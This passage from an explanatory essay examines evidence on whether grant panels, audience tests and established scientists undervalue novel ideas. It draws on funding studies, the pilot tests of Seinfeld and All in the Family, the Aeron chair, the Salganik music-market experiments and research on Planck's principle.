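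Such caution therefore cannot explain the lower average scores of the most novel proposals at the medical school. Subtracting the estimated 2.67 points from a proposal that would otherwise score 6 would be justified if novelty cut its chance of success by a little under half. Novelty may have that effect, but a panel that rejects most novel proposals will rarely learn whether they would have succeeded.

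The formula also gives a second reason why the similar spread of scores there for novel and conventional proposals is weak evidence of bias. A careful judge who finds novel proposals hard to assess will keep her estimates of them close together, which can offset the greater variation in their quality.

### Discounting twice

Caution that is reasonable for one judge can become excessive when a panel averages its members' scores. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, and 16 judges' independent impressions of an unfamiliar idea average 8. That average is much more reliable than any single impression, and the best estimate of the idea's quality is 7.4. For a familiar idea with the same average, the best estimate is 7.8, so the unfamiliar idea should lose only 0.4 points.

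If each judge discounts her own impression before reporting it, however, the averages will be 5.6 and 6.5. The gap is still 0.9 points, because averaging the scores does not undo the discount that each judge has applied. The panel would do better to collect the judges' raw impressions and discount the average once. (This assumes that the judges make different mistakes. If an unfamiliar idea misleads them all in the same way, sixteen impressions may be little better than one.)

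Something like a double discount may have happened at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder whose reviewers score proposals independently before a panel meets to choose the winners. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, describe a study by Feliciani and colleagues of ten years of the foundation's decisions. The reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores, but after the panel meetings, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win funding than conventional ones with the same average score. About 21 per cent of proposals in these competitions won funding.

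A panel could defend marking down novel proposals. Proposals near the funding line have above-average scores, and if scores for novel work are less reliable, a high score for a novel proposal deserves less trust. But if the reviewers had already allowed for their own uncertainty in their scores, the panel was discounting for it twice.

### A good average or an occasional breakthrough

A funder that wants the best average result needs only an estimate of each project's expected quality. A funder that wants breakthroughs also needs to know how far a project's result could exceed that estimate. For example, a conventional project might have an expected quality of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and a novel project 4.5 with a standard deviation of 3, both following a bell curve.

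| Result | Conventional project | Novel project |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0.1% | 20% |
| Above 5 | 50% | 43% |
| Above 6 | 16% | 31% |
| Above 8 | 0.1% | 12% |

The conventional project is better on average and much less likely to be a serious disappointment. But if only a result above 8 counts as a breakthrough, the novel project is about 90 times as likely to produce one. This figure depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. If the novel project's standard deviation were 1.5, its chance of a breakthrough would be about 1 per cent, still about seven times that of the conventional project.

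Funders can also spread their risks. A funder that backed 20 such novel projects would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough, compared with 3 per cent for 20 conventional projects. The average quality of the 20 novel projects would usually fall within 0.7 points of 4.5. A funder with many projects therefore has little reason to mark a project down for risk beyond the effect of that risk on its expected result, and even less reason to mark it down out of dislike for unknown odds.

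This calculation assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently. If all 20 depend on the same doubtful theory, they may all fail together. Franzoni and Veugelers point out that funders can find it hard to tell how closely projects' risks are related, especially across fields. Most panels do not try, because they assess proposals one at a time.

The scoring system can also hide the information that such a funder needs. Franzoni and Stephan (2023), as summarised by Franzoni and Veugelers, consider a reviewer who has to rate a project's impact with a single number from 1 to 6. She gives a low score to a project that she thinks could lead to a breakthrough but probably won't, and the same score to one that will almost certainly produce something minor. The form gives her no way to report the difference. A funder could ask separately how valuable the project would be if it succeeded and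 how likely it is to succeed.

Even then, a novel project needs some realistic route to a very good result. Franzoni and Veugelers note that many risky or novel proposals have no significant potential for a breakthrough. It is still unclear whether funding more of them would produce more breakthroughs.

### What novel research has returned

Novel papers do seem to have more variable results, though the difference is much smaller than in the example. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan tracked citations to research articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. They measured novelty by whether an article cited a pair of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. Their VoxEU summary covers 1,056,936 articles, though the 2016 NBER summary gives a sample of 773,311. Only 11 per cent of articles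 made any new combination, and they classed the top 1 per cent in each field as highly novel.

The spread of citations over 14 years was 15 per cent wider for highly novel papers than for papers with no new combinations. The highly novel papers also had 40 per cent higher odds of being among the 1 per cent most cited papers in their field and year. If 1 in 100 ordinary papers reaches that level, about 1.4 in 100 highly novel papers do.

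This advantage applies to papers, but funders pay for projects. If highly novel projects led to a paper less than about 70 per cent as often as ordinary ones, the novel projects would produce no more hits per project. Wang and colleagues could not measure this because their data did not include projects that never led to a paper.

The advantage also took time to appear. When Wang and colleagues counted citations over less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited. They became more likely to be among them only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers, which made new combinations but were outside the top 1 per cent for novelty, needed at least nine years. A funder that judged its grants by two or three years of citations would see only the early disadvantage. It would conclude that novel research does worse and could become more cautious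 as a result.

Highly novel papers became hits because other fields cited them, and were not especially highly cited in their own. A panel of specialists might therefore correctly predict that their colleagues would ignore a project, yet underestimate its value to everyone else. Citations are also an imperfect measure of that value. Recognition may be slow because later researchers needed time to build on a new idea, or because readers were as reluctant to accept it as reviewers had been. If readers share the reviewers' bias toward familiar work, citations will make the reviewers look more accurate than they were.

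Highly novel papers also appeared in journals whose impact factor (the average number of recent citations per article) was 18 per cent lower than for comparable papers. Wang and colleagues suspect that leading journals are reluctant to accept such work. That is hard to reconcile with the preference for novelty that Teplitskiy and colleagues found at 49 journals. But the two teams measured novelty differently, and researchers may not have sent very unusual papers to the leading journals.

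### Does the gamble pay?

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, tried to estimate whether a scientist gains by taking risks. They built a network from about 6.5 million abstracts in biomedical chemistry, linking two chemicals once they had appeared in the same article. They classified each project by its boldest step. A "repeat" project studies only known links, a "new" project links known chemicals for the first time, and a "jump" project introduces a chemical new to the network.

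| Kind of project | Average citations per paper | Success rate needed to match repeat projects |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | – |
| New | 11.00 | 76% of the repeat rate |
| Jump | 12.90 | 65% of the repeat rate |

The last column comes from multiplying the citations a paper receives by the chance that the project leads to a paper. If 80 of every 100 repeat projects led to a paper, at least 61 of every 100 new projects or 52 of every 100 jump projects would have to do so to earn as many citations in total. Foster and colleagues think risky projects are unlikely to succeed that often, and conclude that the extra citations do not compensate scientists for the risk.

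They may be right, but they had no data on failures. The articles they studied all came from projects that produced something publishable, so the actual success rates could be above or below the thresholds. The comparison also assumes that every project takes the same resources. If new chemicals take longer to study than old ones, jump projects would need an even higher success rate.

The share of new links in the literature hardly changed between 1983 and 2008, even though the number of possible new links grew from 22 times the number of known ones to 188 times. Most of the possible links were probably worthless, so this alone does not show that scientists were too cautious. Foster and colleagues argue that scientists still missed opportunities.

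Caution may be sensible for scientists even if it is bad for the funder. A scientist has one career, which a few failures in a row can end, whereas a funder can average its results over thousands of grants. Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists who do take risks are partly hoping for exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists did, and so did scientists who wrote the most cited articles. But looking at prizewinners does not show how many scientists took the same risks and won nothing, so a young chemist cannot use the comparison to decide whether to take them.

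Changing direction seems to be a worse bet. Hill and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that scientists' work has less impact the further they move from their earlier research. They call this the pivot penalty, and Franzoni and Veugelers add that it seems to have grown. Xiang, David and colleagues write in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) that Hill and colleagues' evidence supports the explanation that scientists leave behind much of their expertise, reputation and professional network when they pivot.

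A pivot is new to the scientist but may be routine for everyone else in the field, so the pivot penalty is weak evidence about the value of unprecedented work. It is more relevant to the NIH renewals, where investigators who had pivoted were less likely to get another round of funding. If their work was likely to have less impact, some of that difference was a risk discount. The discount is easy to defend where the lower impact comes from lost expertise, but not where it comes from lost reputation, because readers may just have paid less attention to equally good work by a newcomer.

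### How reviewers weigh risks against strengths

A reviewer can exaggerate a real risk, or let it affect her judgement of something unrelated. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) tested how reviewers respond to risk by giving 605 experienced grant reviewers short summaries of imaginary proposals. Every reviewer rated one proposal with no weaknesses and one with a risky approach, a less experienced investigator or both. All the summaries described the hypotheses as novel, and the three risky versions used the same text on significance and innovation.

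The risky proposal got a worse overall score from 65 per cent of reviewers when the risk came from the investigator, 79 per cent when it came from the approach and 88 per cent when it came from both. Scores also varied more as the risks increased. Gallo and Schmaling used openness to new experiences as a rough measure of risk tolerance, and more open reviewers did not give better scores overall.

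The risks also changed how much the strengths counted. For the proposal without weaknesses, each one-point worsening in a reviewer's innovation score multiplied the odds of a worse overall score by 2.24. With a risky approach, the estimates imply a multiplier of about 0.85, where 1 would mean no relationship. Reviewers still gave weight to significance, whose multiplier fell only from 3.5 to 3.2 with a risky approach, though it dropped to 1.8 when the investigator was risky too.

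Gallo and Schmaling worry that penalties for risk overwhelm rewards for innovation, but an unbiased reviewer would show some of the same pattern. If a project is valuable only when it succeeds, an extra point of value adds 0.9 points to the expected result at a 90 per cent chance of success, but only 0.3 points at a 30 per cent chance. Innovation should therefore count for less in a risky proposal, though it should still count unless the project is almost certain to fail. The summaries also described the risks more precisely than the benefits. For example, they specified that toxic side effects in the first stage would prevent the later stages, but described the benefit only as high potential to help patients.

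Reviewers' ratings of unchanged parts of a proposal are clearer evidence of error, because a discount for risk cannot justify lowering them. Reviewers rated the research environment worse when a proposal had other weaknesses, even though the description of the environment was the same. They also rated the investigator worse when only the approach was risky.

The experiment suggests that a novel hypothesis will do little to help a proposal once reviewers see a specific weakness. This matters for early-stage ideas because they often lack preliminary results. But the experiment varied risk, not novelty, so it does not show that reviewers penalise ideas for being new. The effects could also differ in a real panel, since the reviewers saw only a summary of a few hundred words and fewer than one in ten of the scientists invited took part.

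### Do novel projects do better once they pass?

Economists who study discrimination use outcome tests to look for bias without knowing what happened to rejected applicants. If a bank demands more of applicants from one group, those it accepts should repay their loans more reliably than other borrowers. Similarly, if reviewers hold novel proposals to a higher standard, the ones they accept should turn out better than other accepted proposals.

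Banal-Estañol and colleagues (2019) found, according to Franzoni and Veugelers, that interdisciplinary teams were less likely to win funding from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council but tended to be more successful when they did. The result suggests that the council's panels were too hard on these teams.

Xiang and colleagues found a different pattern in 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large American university. Of the applicants, 38.5 per cent wanted to enter a different field from that of their last degree. After adjustments for grades, test scores and other characteristics, the average such applicant was 5.3 per cent less likely to be admitted, a drop of 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15 per cent. Among those who enrolled, the rate of graduation at any given time was 10.7 per cent lower. They did not publish more or receive more citations, and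 they were no more likely to be among the most productive or most cited fifth of their cohort.

If committees had unfairly raised the bar for these applicants, those admitted should have done better than their classmates. The results look more like a discount for risk, and perhaps one that was too small. But slow graduation may only mean that a physicist had to take extra biology courses. Admission also depends on more than expected publications, and the students had moved into fields that were new to them, which doesn't guarantee that their ideas were new.

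Both comparisons have a general problem. A bar determines the quality of the weakest proposal that passes, but researchers usually compare the average quality of all those that pass. In the hypothetical cases below, three proposals of each kind pass, and the numbers are their true quality.

| | Conventional winners | Novel winners | What the averages suggest | What the panel did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
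| Case 1 | 6, 7, 8 (average 7) | 6, 8, 10 (average 8) | Bias against novelty | Used a bar of 6 for both |
| Case 2 | 6, 8, 10 (average 8) | 7, 7.5, 8 (average 7.5) | Bias in favour of novelty | Used a bar of 7 for novel proposals only |

Funded novel proposals could do better on average than other funded proposals even if reviewers don't underrate them, because novel proposals vary more in quality and so more of them are far above the bar. The finding that highly novel papers appear in less prestigious journals but become hits more often is ambiguous in the same way. Journals may underrate these papers, or the papers' results may simply vary more.

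A better test would compare only the proposals that barely passed. In the first case, the weakest winners of both kinds have a quality of 6, which correctly suggests no bias. In the second, the weakest novel winner is one point better than the weakest conventional one. Funders that rank their applications could identify these marginal winners. But if the results of marginal novel projects had a standard deviation of 3 and those of conventional ones a standard deviation of 1, a researcher would need about 80 of each to have a good chance of detecting a one-point difference between their averages. It might also take a decade to learn how the novel projects had turned out.

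The right comparison also depends on the funder's aim. A funder that wants breakthroughs should accept marginal novel projects that do worse on average, provided enough of them do exceptionally well. If its marginal novel projects did as well on average as its conventional ones and produced far more breakthroughs, its bar for novelty would be too high for that aim, even though comparing averages would show no bias.

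An outcome test can be used when results from rejected proposals are missing, but it cannot show how many good proposals a panel turned down or how much they would have achieved. It also doesn't cover ideas that scientists never submitted. If a panel's bar for unprecedented work is so high that nothing passes, there are no results from such work to compare.

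## Why did audience tests misjudge some new products and shows?

Companies occasionally release a product that tested badly with audiences, and can then see from its sales whether the test was wrong. Funding panels rarely get to check their rejections this way. A few of these products became enormous successes. The records of these cases don't clearly show that the public rejects whatever is new, though people often cite them as proof.

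### How a pilot test works

A pilot is a trial episode of a proposed television series. In the late 1980s, the American network NBC typically recruited 400 households by telephone to watch a pilot on an unused cable channel, according to Battaglio's *The Research Memo That Almost Killed Seinfeld*. A researcher then called to collect their reactions. The research department summarised these in a memo and rated the pilot weak, moderate or strong. Executives considered this rating when choosing the autumn schedule.

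Other networks recorded reactions during the screening. Gladwell, in *Blink*, describes a theatre in Hollywood where viewers turned a dial between "very dull" and "very good", and researchers converted the dial readings into a score from 1 to 100. CBS gave viewers a green button to press when they liked what they saw and a red one to press when they didn't. Time's *Panic Buttons* reported in the 1960s that such tests increasingly influenced programming, and that one company was about to add electrodes to measure viewers' sweating. Manufacturers also run concept tests, in which people see only a description or picture of a product and say whether they would buy it.

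Random error is a minor problem in a test with 400 people. If 30 per cent of the public would watch a show again, the figure in a random sample of that size will usually be between 25 and 35 per cent. But a larger sample, like a larger grant panel, would not remove a bias that most of its members share. The people who agree to take part may also differ from the show's eventual audience.

### The report on Seinfeld

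NBC tested *The Seinfeld Chronicles* in 1989 and rated it weak. According to the test memo, no segment of the audience was eager to watch it again. Viewers liked Jerry Seinfeld's stand-up routines but not the scenes of him and his friends in everyday places. "You can't get too excited about going to the Laundromat," one viewer said. They also found the switches between the two disorienting and wanted a better supporting cast. NBC left the show off its autumn schedule. The show was renamed *Seinfeld* and later earned $4 billion, by Battaglio's account.

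Warren Littlefield, an NBC executive who had supported *Seinfeld*, blames the research. He writes in TVWeek's *How 'Seinfeld' broke the mold* (2001) that it identifies what is familiar and rarely rewards originality. But the show changed between NBC's test and its success. At the network's request, the producers added a woman, Elaine (Julia Louis-Dreyfus), to the main cast. They also developed the other characters and eventually fitted up to five storylines into an episode. The test viewers who had asked for a better supporting cast may have been right.

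The public did not embrace *Seinfeld* at once either. Nearly 11 per cent of American households watched the pilot when NBC broadcast it in July 1989, and four more episodes drew respectable ratings in 1990. In the autumn of 1992, the show had only 17 per cent of the sets in use, while a rival comedy on ABC had 35 per cent. NBC then advertised it heavily during the Super Bowl and moved it to the slot after *Cheers*, one of the network's biggest hits, and its ratings rose sharply. By then viewers had also had more than three years to get used to it. We cannot tell from the ratings how much the advertising, the new slot and familiarity each contributed.

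(The quotations from the memo are solid, since both Battaglio and Littlefield worked from the document, but other details vary. Battaglio has two dozen executives at the first screening and Littlefield has forty. To pay for the four episodes, NBC gave up one Bob Hope special in Battaglio's version and "a few specials" in Littlefield's.)

### Did a test sink All in the Family?

ABC turned down two pilots of *All in the Family*, a comedy about a loud-mouthed bigot and his family, before CBS aired it in January 1971. According to Gladwell, 400 viewers in the Hollywood theatre scored the show in the low 40s, while a good comedy would score in the mid-70s. It then topped the American ratings for five years.

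Gladwell published that score more than three decades after the test, and people involved remember the rejection differently. Leonard Goldenson, who ran ABC, said in an interview quoted by DoYouRemember that the executives thought both pilots were terrific but passed because they felt the public would not accept jokes about ethnic groups. Schaefer's *An Unaired All In The Family Episode Cost ABC $250K* reports that Norman Lear, the show's producer, recalled that the studio audience roared with laughter and that ABC was afraid. EBSCO's *All in the Family Confronts Controversial Issues* agrees with Gladwell that ABC declined the show after a poor test. Both explanations may be partly true, because a low score would have given nervous executives another reason to refuse.

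EBSCO adds that some sociologists think many test viewers liked the show but were ashamed to say so. If so, shame rather than unfamiliarity lowered the score, and a more private way of answering might have raised it, although turning a dial is already more private than laughing out loud.

*All in the Family* changed less than *Seinfeld* did. Rosenberg (1990), in *Remembering the Lenny Bruce of TV Sitcoms*, reports that the first episode on CBS was almost identical to the one ABC had rejected, although different actors played the daughter and her husband. Only 15 per cent of the sets in use were tuned to the premiere. The ratings began to climb in May and reached first place by September, which fits the idea that viewers got used to the show. However, the small first audience is weak evidence that viewers initially disliked it, because most people who missed the premiere had never seen the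 show. It had also started in a bad time slot.

### The chair that looked wrong

The Aeron, an office chair that the American company Herman Miller launched in 1994, has a visible plastic frame and a mesh seat instead of upholstery. From May 1992, the company had office workers sit in prototypes for at least half a day and rate them from 1 to 10. It wanted a comfort score of at least 7.5 before going to market. Gladwell, who quotes people who worked on the chair, gives these figures:

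| | Early prototypes | Before launch | Years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | about 4.75 | above 8 | not given |
| Looks | between 2 and 3 | never above 6 | 8 |

The comfort scores rose as Herman Miller kept improving the chair between tests, so they are not an example of a failed test. Some of the rise may have come from people losing their fear that the wiry frame would not hold them, but nobody measured this separately.

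The scores for looks are better evidence that dislike can fade, because they rose further after the launch. Bill Dowell, who led the research, suspected that people had said "ugly" when they meant "different". But the early hostility was real. *Grant Gibson on Herman Miller's remastered Aeron* quotes a design journalist who in 1995 called the chair a "nightmarish amalgam" of everything he disliked about office design. By the end of the decade, the Aeron had won awards, appeared in films and become a status symbol in Silicon Valley. People may have come to like its looks because they had seen it often, or because successful companies owned it. Gladwell does not say who gave the later score of 8, and Herman Miller's own history of the chair, *Aeron by Bill Stumpf and Don Chadwick*, lists awards but no test scores.

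### The failures nobody retells

Most products that do badly in tests and then fail are soon forgotten. Some odd-looking products never win people over. Gladwell himself mentions the Edsel, a car Ford launched in the 1950s that people still thought looked funny years later.

Even a useful test will sometimes miss a hit. According to Battaglio, NBC rated a large majority of its pilots weak. Suppose that it tests 100 pilots in a round, of which 6 would become hits if they got the chance:

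| Test result | Pilots | Potential hits | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Moderate or strong | 20 | 4 | 20% |

A pilot with a better rating is eight times as likely to become a hit, so the network would be foolish to ignore the test. But a third of the potential hits test badly. If the network airs 10 randomly chosen pilots with weak ratings in each round, it can expect about one hit and 39 failures every four rounds, and journalists will write about the hit rather than the failures.

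The figures are invented, but the pattern is similar to one that Preston Beckman, who headed ratings research at NBC at the time, described to Battaglio. Beckman said that shows that tested badly often got on the air but very rarely became big hits. Littlefield concedes that the research department correctly predicted that *The Cosby Show* and *The Golden Girls* would be hits, though he thinks those were easy to spot. Tests can also be right when insiders are wrong. In Next TV's *David Poltrack's Triumphs and Frustrations in TV Research*, Poltrack, the former head of research at CBS, says that *Dr. Quinn, Medicine Woman*, a western with a female lead, was the network's highest-testing show when neither its programmers nor its advertisers wanted it, and it was an immediate success.

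These recollections come from people with reputations to defend, and they do not measure how accurate the tests were. To measure accuracy, researchers would need the test scores and ratings of every pilot that a network aired, and a measure of how unusual each one was. Even then, a network's decisions could make its tests look more accurate than they are. If networks give the best time slots and the most advertising to shows that tested well, those shows will do better partly because of the test. CBS did not promote *All in the Family* before its first season, according to Gladwell.

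### Asking about a future people cannot picture

Tests are probably less accurate for very new products. In *Measuring Preferences for Really New Products* (2003), the marketing researcher Steve Hoeffler found that people were less certain how useful these products would be to them than they were about improvements to existing products. He also explored whether people could give better answers if they first imagined using the product or compared it with something they knew.

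Uncertainty alone need not make a test wrong on average, but a shared mistake will, such as assuming that a chair without cushions must be uncomfortable. People can correct that mistake by sitting in the chair for a morning, but not by looking at a picture of it. Misjudging what a product will be like to use is different from reporting a real dislike that later fades with exposure.

Some tests also asked people to predict reactions they could not yet observe, either other people's or their own. In late 1993, Herman Miller showed the Aeron to facility managers, who buy chairs for other people. They said it would be impossible to sell to companies unless it had a solid fabric cover. They had to predict what their employers and colleagues would accept, and a focus group could not show them the prestige the chair would later have in Silicon Valley. *Seinfeld* test viewers had a similar problem,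 because 23 minutes gave them little idea of how the show would feel once they had known the characters for three years.

### One set of songs, eight histories

Some successes may be impossible to forecast, however well test audiences answer. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this with a music website. Its 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults recruited online, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the band and song names, while the others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song.

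The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds". Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, and participants saw only the download counts from their own world. This let the researchers observe eight separate histories of the same market, which is impossible for a real song or television series.

The participants who chose independently were in effect a large, careful audience test. They heard the finished songs, came from the same population as the eventual buyers and did not know what anyone else thought. Salganik and colleagues measured each song's quality by its share of these participants' downloads. This measure only partly predicted success in the eight worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

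To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared a song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. If a song had 6 per cent of downloads in one world, 2 per cent in another and 1 per cent in a third, the differences would be 4, 5 and 1 points, an average of 3.3. As a baseline, they made the same comparison between two random halves of the independent participants, repeating the split a thousand times. The worlds differed more than the random groups did. The differences between worlds were even larger in a second experiment, where the site listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads when people could see the download counts.

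A follow-up experiment showed that false popularity could become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the song popularity ranking seen by some of the 12,207 participants. Most songs that falsely appeared popular gained popularity, and most that falsely appeared unpopular lost it, although the reversal did not last for the market as a whole.

Other researchers dispute how much of this comes from people following one another. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), which repeated the experiment with AI-generated images, notes that when songs were listed by popularity, the popular ones were also easier to find. It cites a study by Hogg and Lerman in which an item's position mattered twice as much as social influence, and another experiment that found no social influence. But position cannot explain the results of Salganik and colleagues'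 first experiment, because the site placed the songs at random for each participant.

The design of the market also matters. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) argues that if a site lists songs by quality instead of popularity, social influence turns the best songs into blockbusters and the market becomes predictable. But the site would first need something like an audience test to find out which songs were best.

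The experiment did not measure how unusual the songs were, so it cannot show that novel work is harder to forecast than conventional work. It does change how to read the famous misses, because each was judged against the one outcome that happened. *Seinfeld* became a hit, but with a different time slot or less patient executives, the same show might have disappeared after four episodes, and the memo would have seemed accurate.

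### Telling the causes apart

Researchers could separate the three causes with different experiments. They could test whether dislike fades by showing people an unchanged product several times, without telling them what others think, and comparing any change in opinion with the change for an ordinary product. They could test whether people misjudge how they will use a product by lending it to them for a month and comparing their later ratings with their first predictions. Measuring how much depends on chance and social influence would require releasing the product to several groups that cannot see one another's choices.

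A company that only wants to know whether a product will sell has the cheaper option of releasing a little of it and watching how it does. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) reports a method that could identify the most successful songs in the music experiment from very early downloads, after social influence had begun to affect them. NBC's order of four episodes served a similar purpose. The summer ratings were only decent, but they held up well among young men, whom advertisers valued, and NBC ordered 13 more. Herman Miller could not test the Aeron this cheaply because it had to retool its factory before it could sell the first chair.

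## Do established scientists hold back new theories?

A new scientific theory may take decades to gain acceptance, and the people who judge it have often built their careers on the theory it would replace. The German physicist Max Planck, who introduced the quantum in 1900, wrote in his autobiography, published in German in 1948, that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a generation grows up knowing it from the start, rather than because the opponents are convinced. This view, often shortened to "science advances one funeral at a time", is now called Planck's principle.

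Planck's remark was a little more careful than its best-known English translation, which leaves out the word "usually" found in the version in *The Development of Elementary Quantum Theory from 1900 to 1927* (2016). *Water ascent in trees and lianas* traces the remark to Planck's own experience with his 1879 dissertation on thermodynamics, which the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff rejected and Hermann von Helmholtz apparently never read. But Helmholtz soon recognised the importance of the same ideas in other people's work, so he at least was an exception to Planck's remark.

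Planck's principle combines three claims: older scientists accept new theories later than younger ones, they stop others from pursuing those theories, and fields change by replacing people rather than persuading them. Each could be true without the others, as Planck's own conduct shows. According to *Planck, Photon Statistics, and Bose-Einstein Condensation* (2007), he strongly disagreed with Einstein's 1905 paper on light quanta but let it appear in a leading physics journal, even though he had the main say in what the journal published. He was also one of the earliest supporters of relativity, although he was already in his late forties.

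### Are older scientists slower to change their minds?

In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the claim that older scientists resist new theories, using British scientists' reactions to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. They looked at who accepted the evolution of species between 1859 and 1869, and when. Those who held out were about ten years older on average than those who accepted it, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance.

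These two results are compatible because ages vary so much within each group. Suppose a quarter of scientists reject the theory, they are ten years older on average than the rest, and ages in both groups have a standard deviation of 15 years. Age would then explain only about 8 per cent of the variation in who accepts the theory. Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, reports that age had no influence among 78 scientists over the same decade. That claim seems too strong.

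The test also covers only part of Darwin's theory. As the historian Edward Larson explains, "Darwinism" in 1868 could mean either that species descend from other species or that natural selection drives the process. The idea of descent was older than Darwin and already well on its way to acceptance. A scientist's age might have mattered more for accepting natural selection, the less familiar idea.

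Geologists' reactions to plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, contradict Planck more directly. Peter Messeri found in 1988 that older geologists adopted the theory sooner than younger ones. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* suggests that unorthodox views were less risky for them because their jobs were more secure. Messeri expected that once a theory became respectable, this advantage would disappear and younger scientists would convert faster. If he is right, a study's findings about age will depend on which stage of a theory's acceptance it examines.

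Plate tectonics also spread too fast for deaths and retirements to explain it. The physicist James Trefil writes that geologists gave up the old view in less than five years, after new data began to arrive in the mid-1960s. If a scientific career lasts 40 years, only about one geologist in eight would have left the profession by then. In *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019), a scientist who took part recalls that he and his colleagues adopted the theory because it explained their measurements so well. Replacing scientists can matter more when they are too stubborn to be persuaded. In a computer simulation in *Social Effects in Science* (2009), replacing those who held extreme opinions helped the better theory to spread, but a simulation cannot show how stubborn real scientists are.

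Evidence from everyday research gives more support to Planck's view that established scientists resist new ideas. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* analyses the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 and reports that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. But the papers most likely to build on new ideas had a young first author and a more experienced last author, usually the head of the laboratory. Older scientists may therefore be helping younger ones try new ideas.

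Measures of status give mixed results too. *How scientists perceive the evolutionary origin of human traits* reports a survey about the heterodox hypothesis that human ancestors adapted to life in or near water. The number of papers scientists had written did not predict how credible they found the hypothesis. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that senior scientists adopted fewer research ideas generated by AI. But senior scientists may already have enough ideas, and scientists in general preferred ideas that resembled their own work. Age and seniority are weak guides to whether someone will accept a new theory. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) argues that inertia often comes from the position and influence of a field's leaders.

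### When a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how much influence leading scientists have by looking at what happened to their fields after they died. The study covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the five years before death, the researchers used PubMed's related-articles tool to define a small subfield around it.

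Subfields grow and shrink for many reasons, so the researchers estimated what would have happened if the star had lived by looking at similar papers by stars who survived. The matched papers appeared in the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two stars were no more than five years apart in age. For example, the researchers matched a 1998 paper on yeast in *Science* by Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, with one on hepatitis C by Alan Perelson. They compared 3,076 subfields that lost a star with 31,142 that did not. The two groups had followed similar trends before the deaths, which makes it more likely that the deaths caused the later differences.

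After a star died, the number of articles by former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the articles. In a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 articles, this means about 2 fewer from co-authors and nearly 8 more from other scientists. (The researchers left out the star's own articles, so the star's absence did not itself lower the count.)

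The increase was largest among the articles that later received the most citations:

| Citation rank among articles of the same year | Change in articles by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Top quarter, but not top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5%, but not top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are too small to distinguish from zero. Citations suggest that the newcomers did more than fill the gap with minor papers, but citations do not show that the new work was correct.

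Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent ideas, and the growth came from articles that cited no earlier work from within the subfield. Their articles generally did not overturn what researchers in the subfield already believed. Planck was probably thinking of scientific revolutions, but Azoulay and his co-authors were studying ordinary scientific progress.

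Many of the newcomers were established scientists from other fields, so this was not simply a new generation taking over from an old one. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. The estimated effect for those who died at an advanced age was small and imprecise. If old age made scientists hold back their fields, one would expect a larger effect among those who died old, unless the oldest stars had already lost much of their influence.

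### Staying out of a star's way

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge an eminent scientist. Outsiders' papers increased by about 13 per cent after the deaths of stars with above-median citations, but by only about 4 per cent after the deaths of the others. The stars do not seem to have blocked outsiders by rejecting their work. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant review panels and another three edited journals. Leaving these six out hardly changed the results.

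A star's allies may have kept some control after the star died. In subfields that had lost one of the more eminent stars, outsiders' output rose by about 14 per cent where few or none of the star's collaborators had served on NIH panels, but showed no clear increase where more of them had. Outsiders' output also grew less in subfields whose members often wrote papers together. These comparisons are only correlations, and many of the differences could be due to chance.

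Nobody asked the outsiders why they had stayed away. They may have expected the star to reject their ideas, or to solve the most promising problems first, which would be ordinary competition rather than resistance to novelty. A star's death may also free up grant money, and outsiders did win more NIH grants for work in the affected subfields. However, their total numbers of grants and publications did not rise, so the new work seems to have replaced work they would have done in other subfields. The affected subfields gained highly cited work, but it is unclear whether science as a whole gained anything.

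The study is about who enters and who controls a field, and it has no evidence about how individuals judged novel ideas. A grant panel with no familiarity bias would still see few unconventional proposals if outsiders were too discouraged to apply. More open-minded reviewers would then help only if potential applicants heard about the change and believed it. But a professor who dislikes every new theory can do little damage without influence over jobs, grants or reputations.

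### Why a field may need some stubbornness

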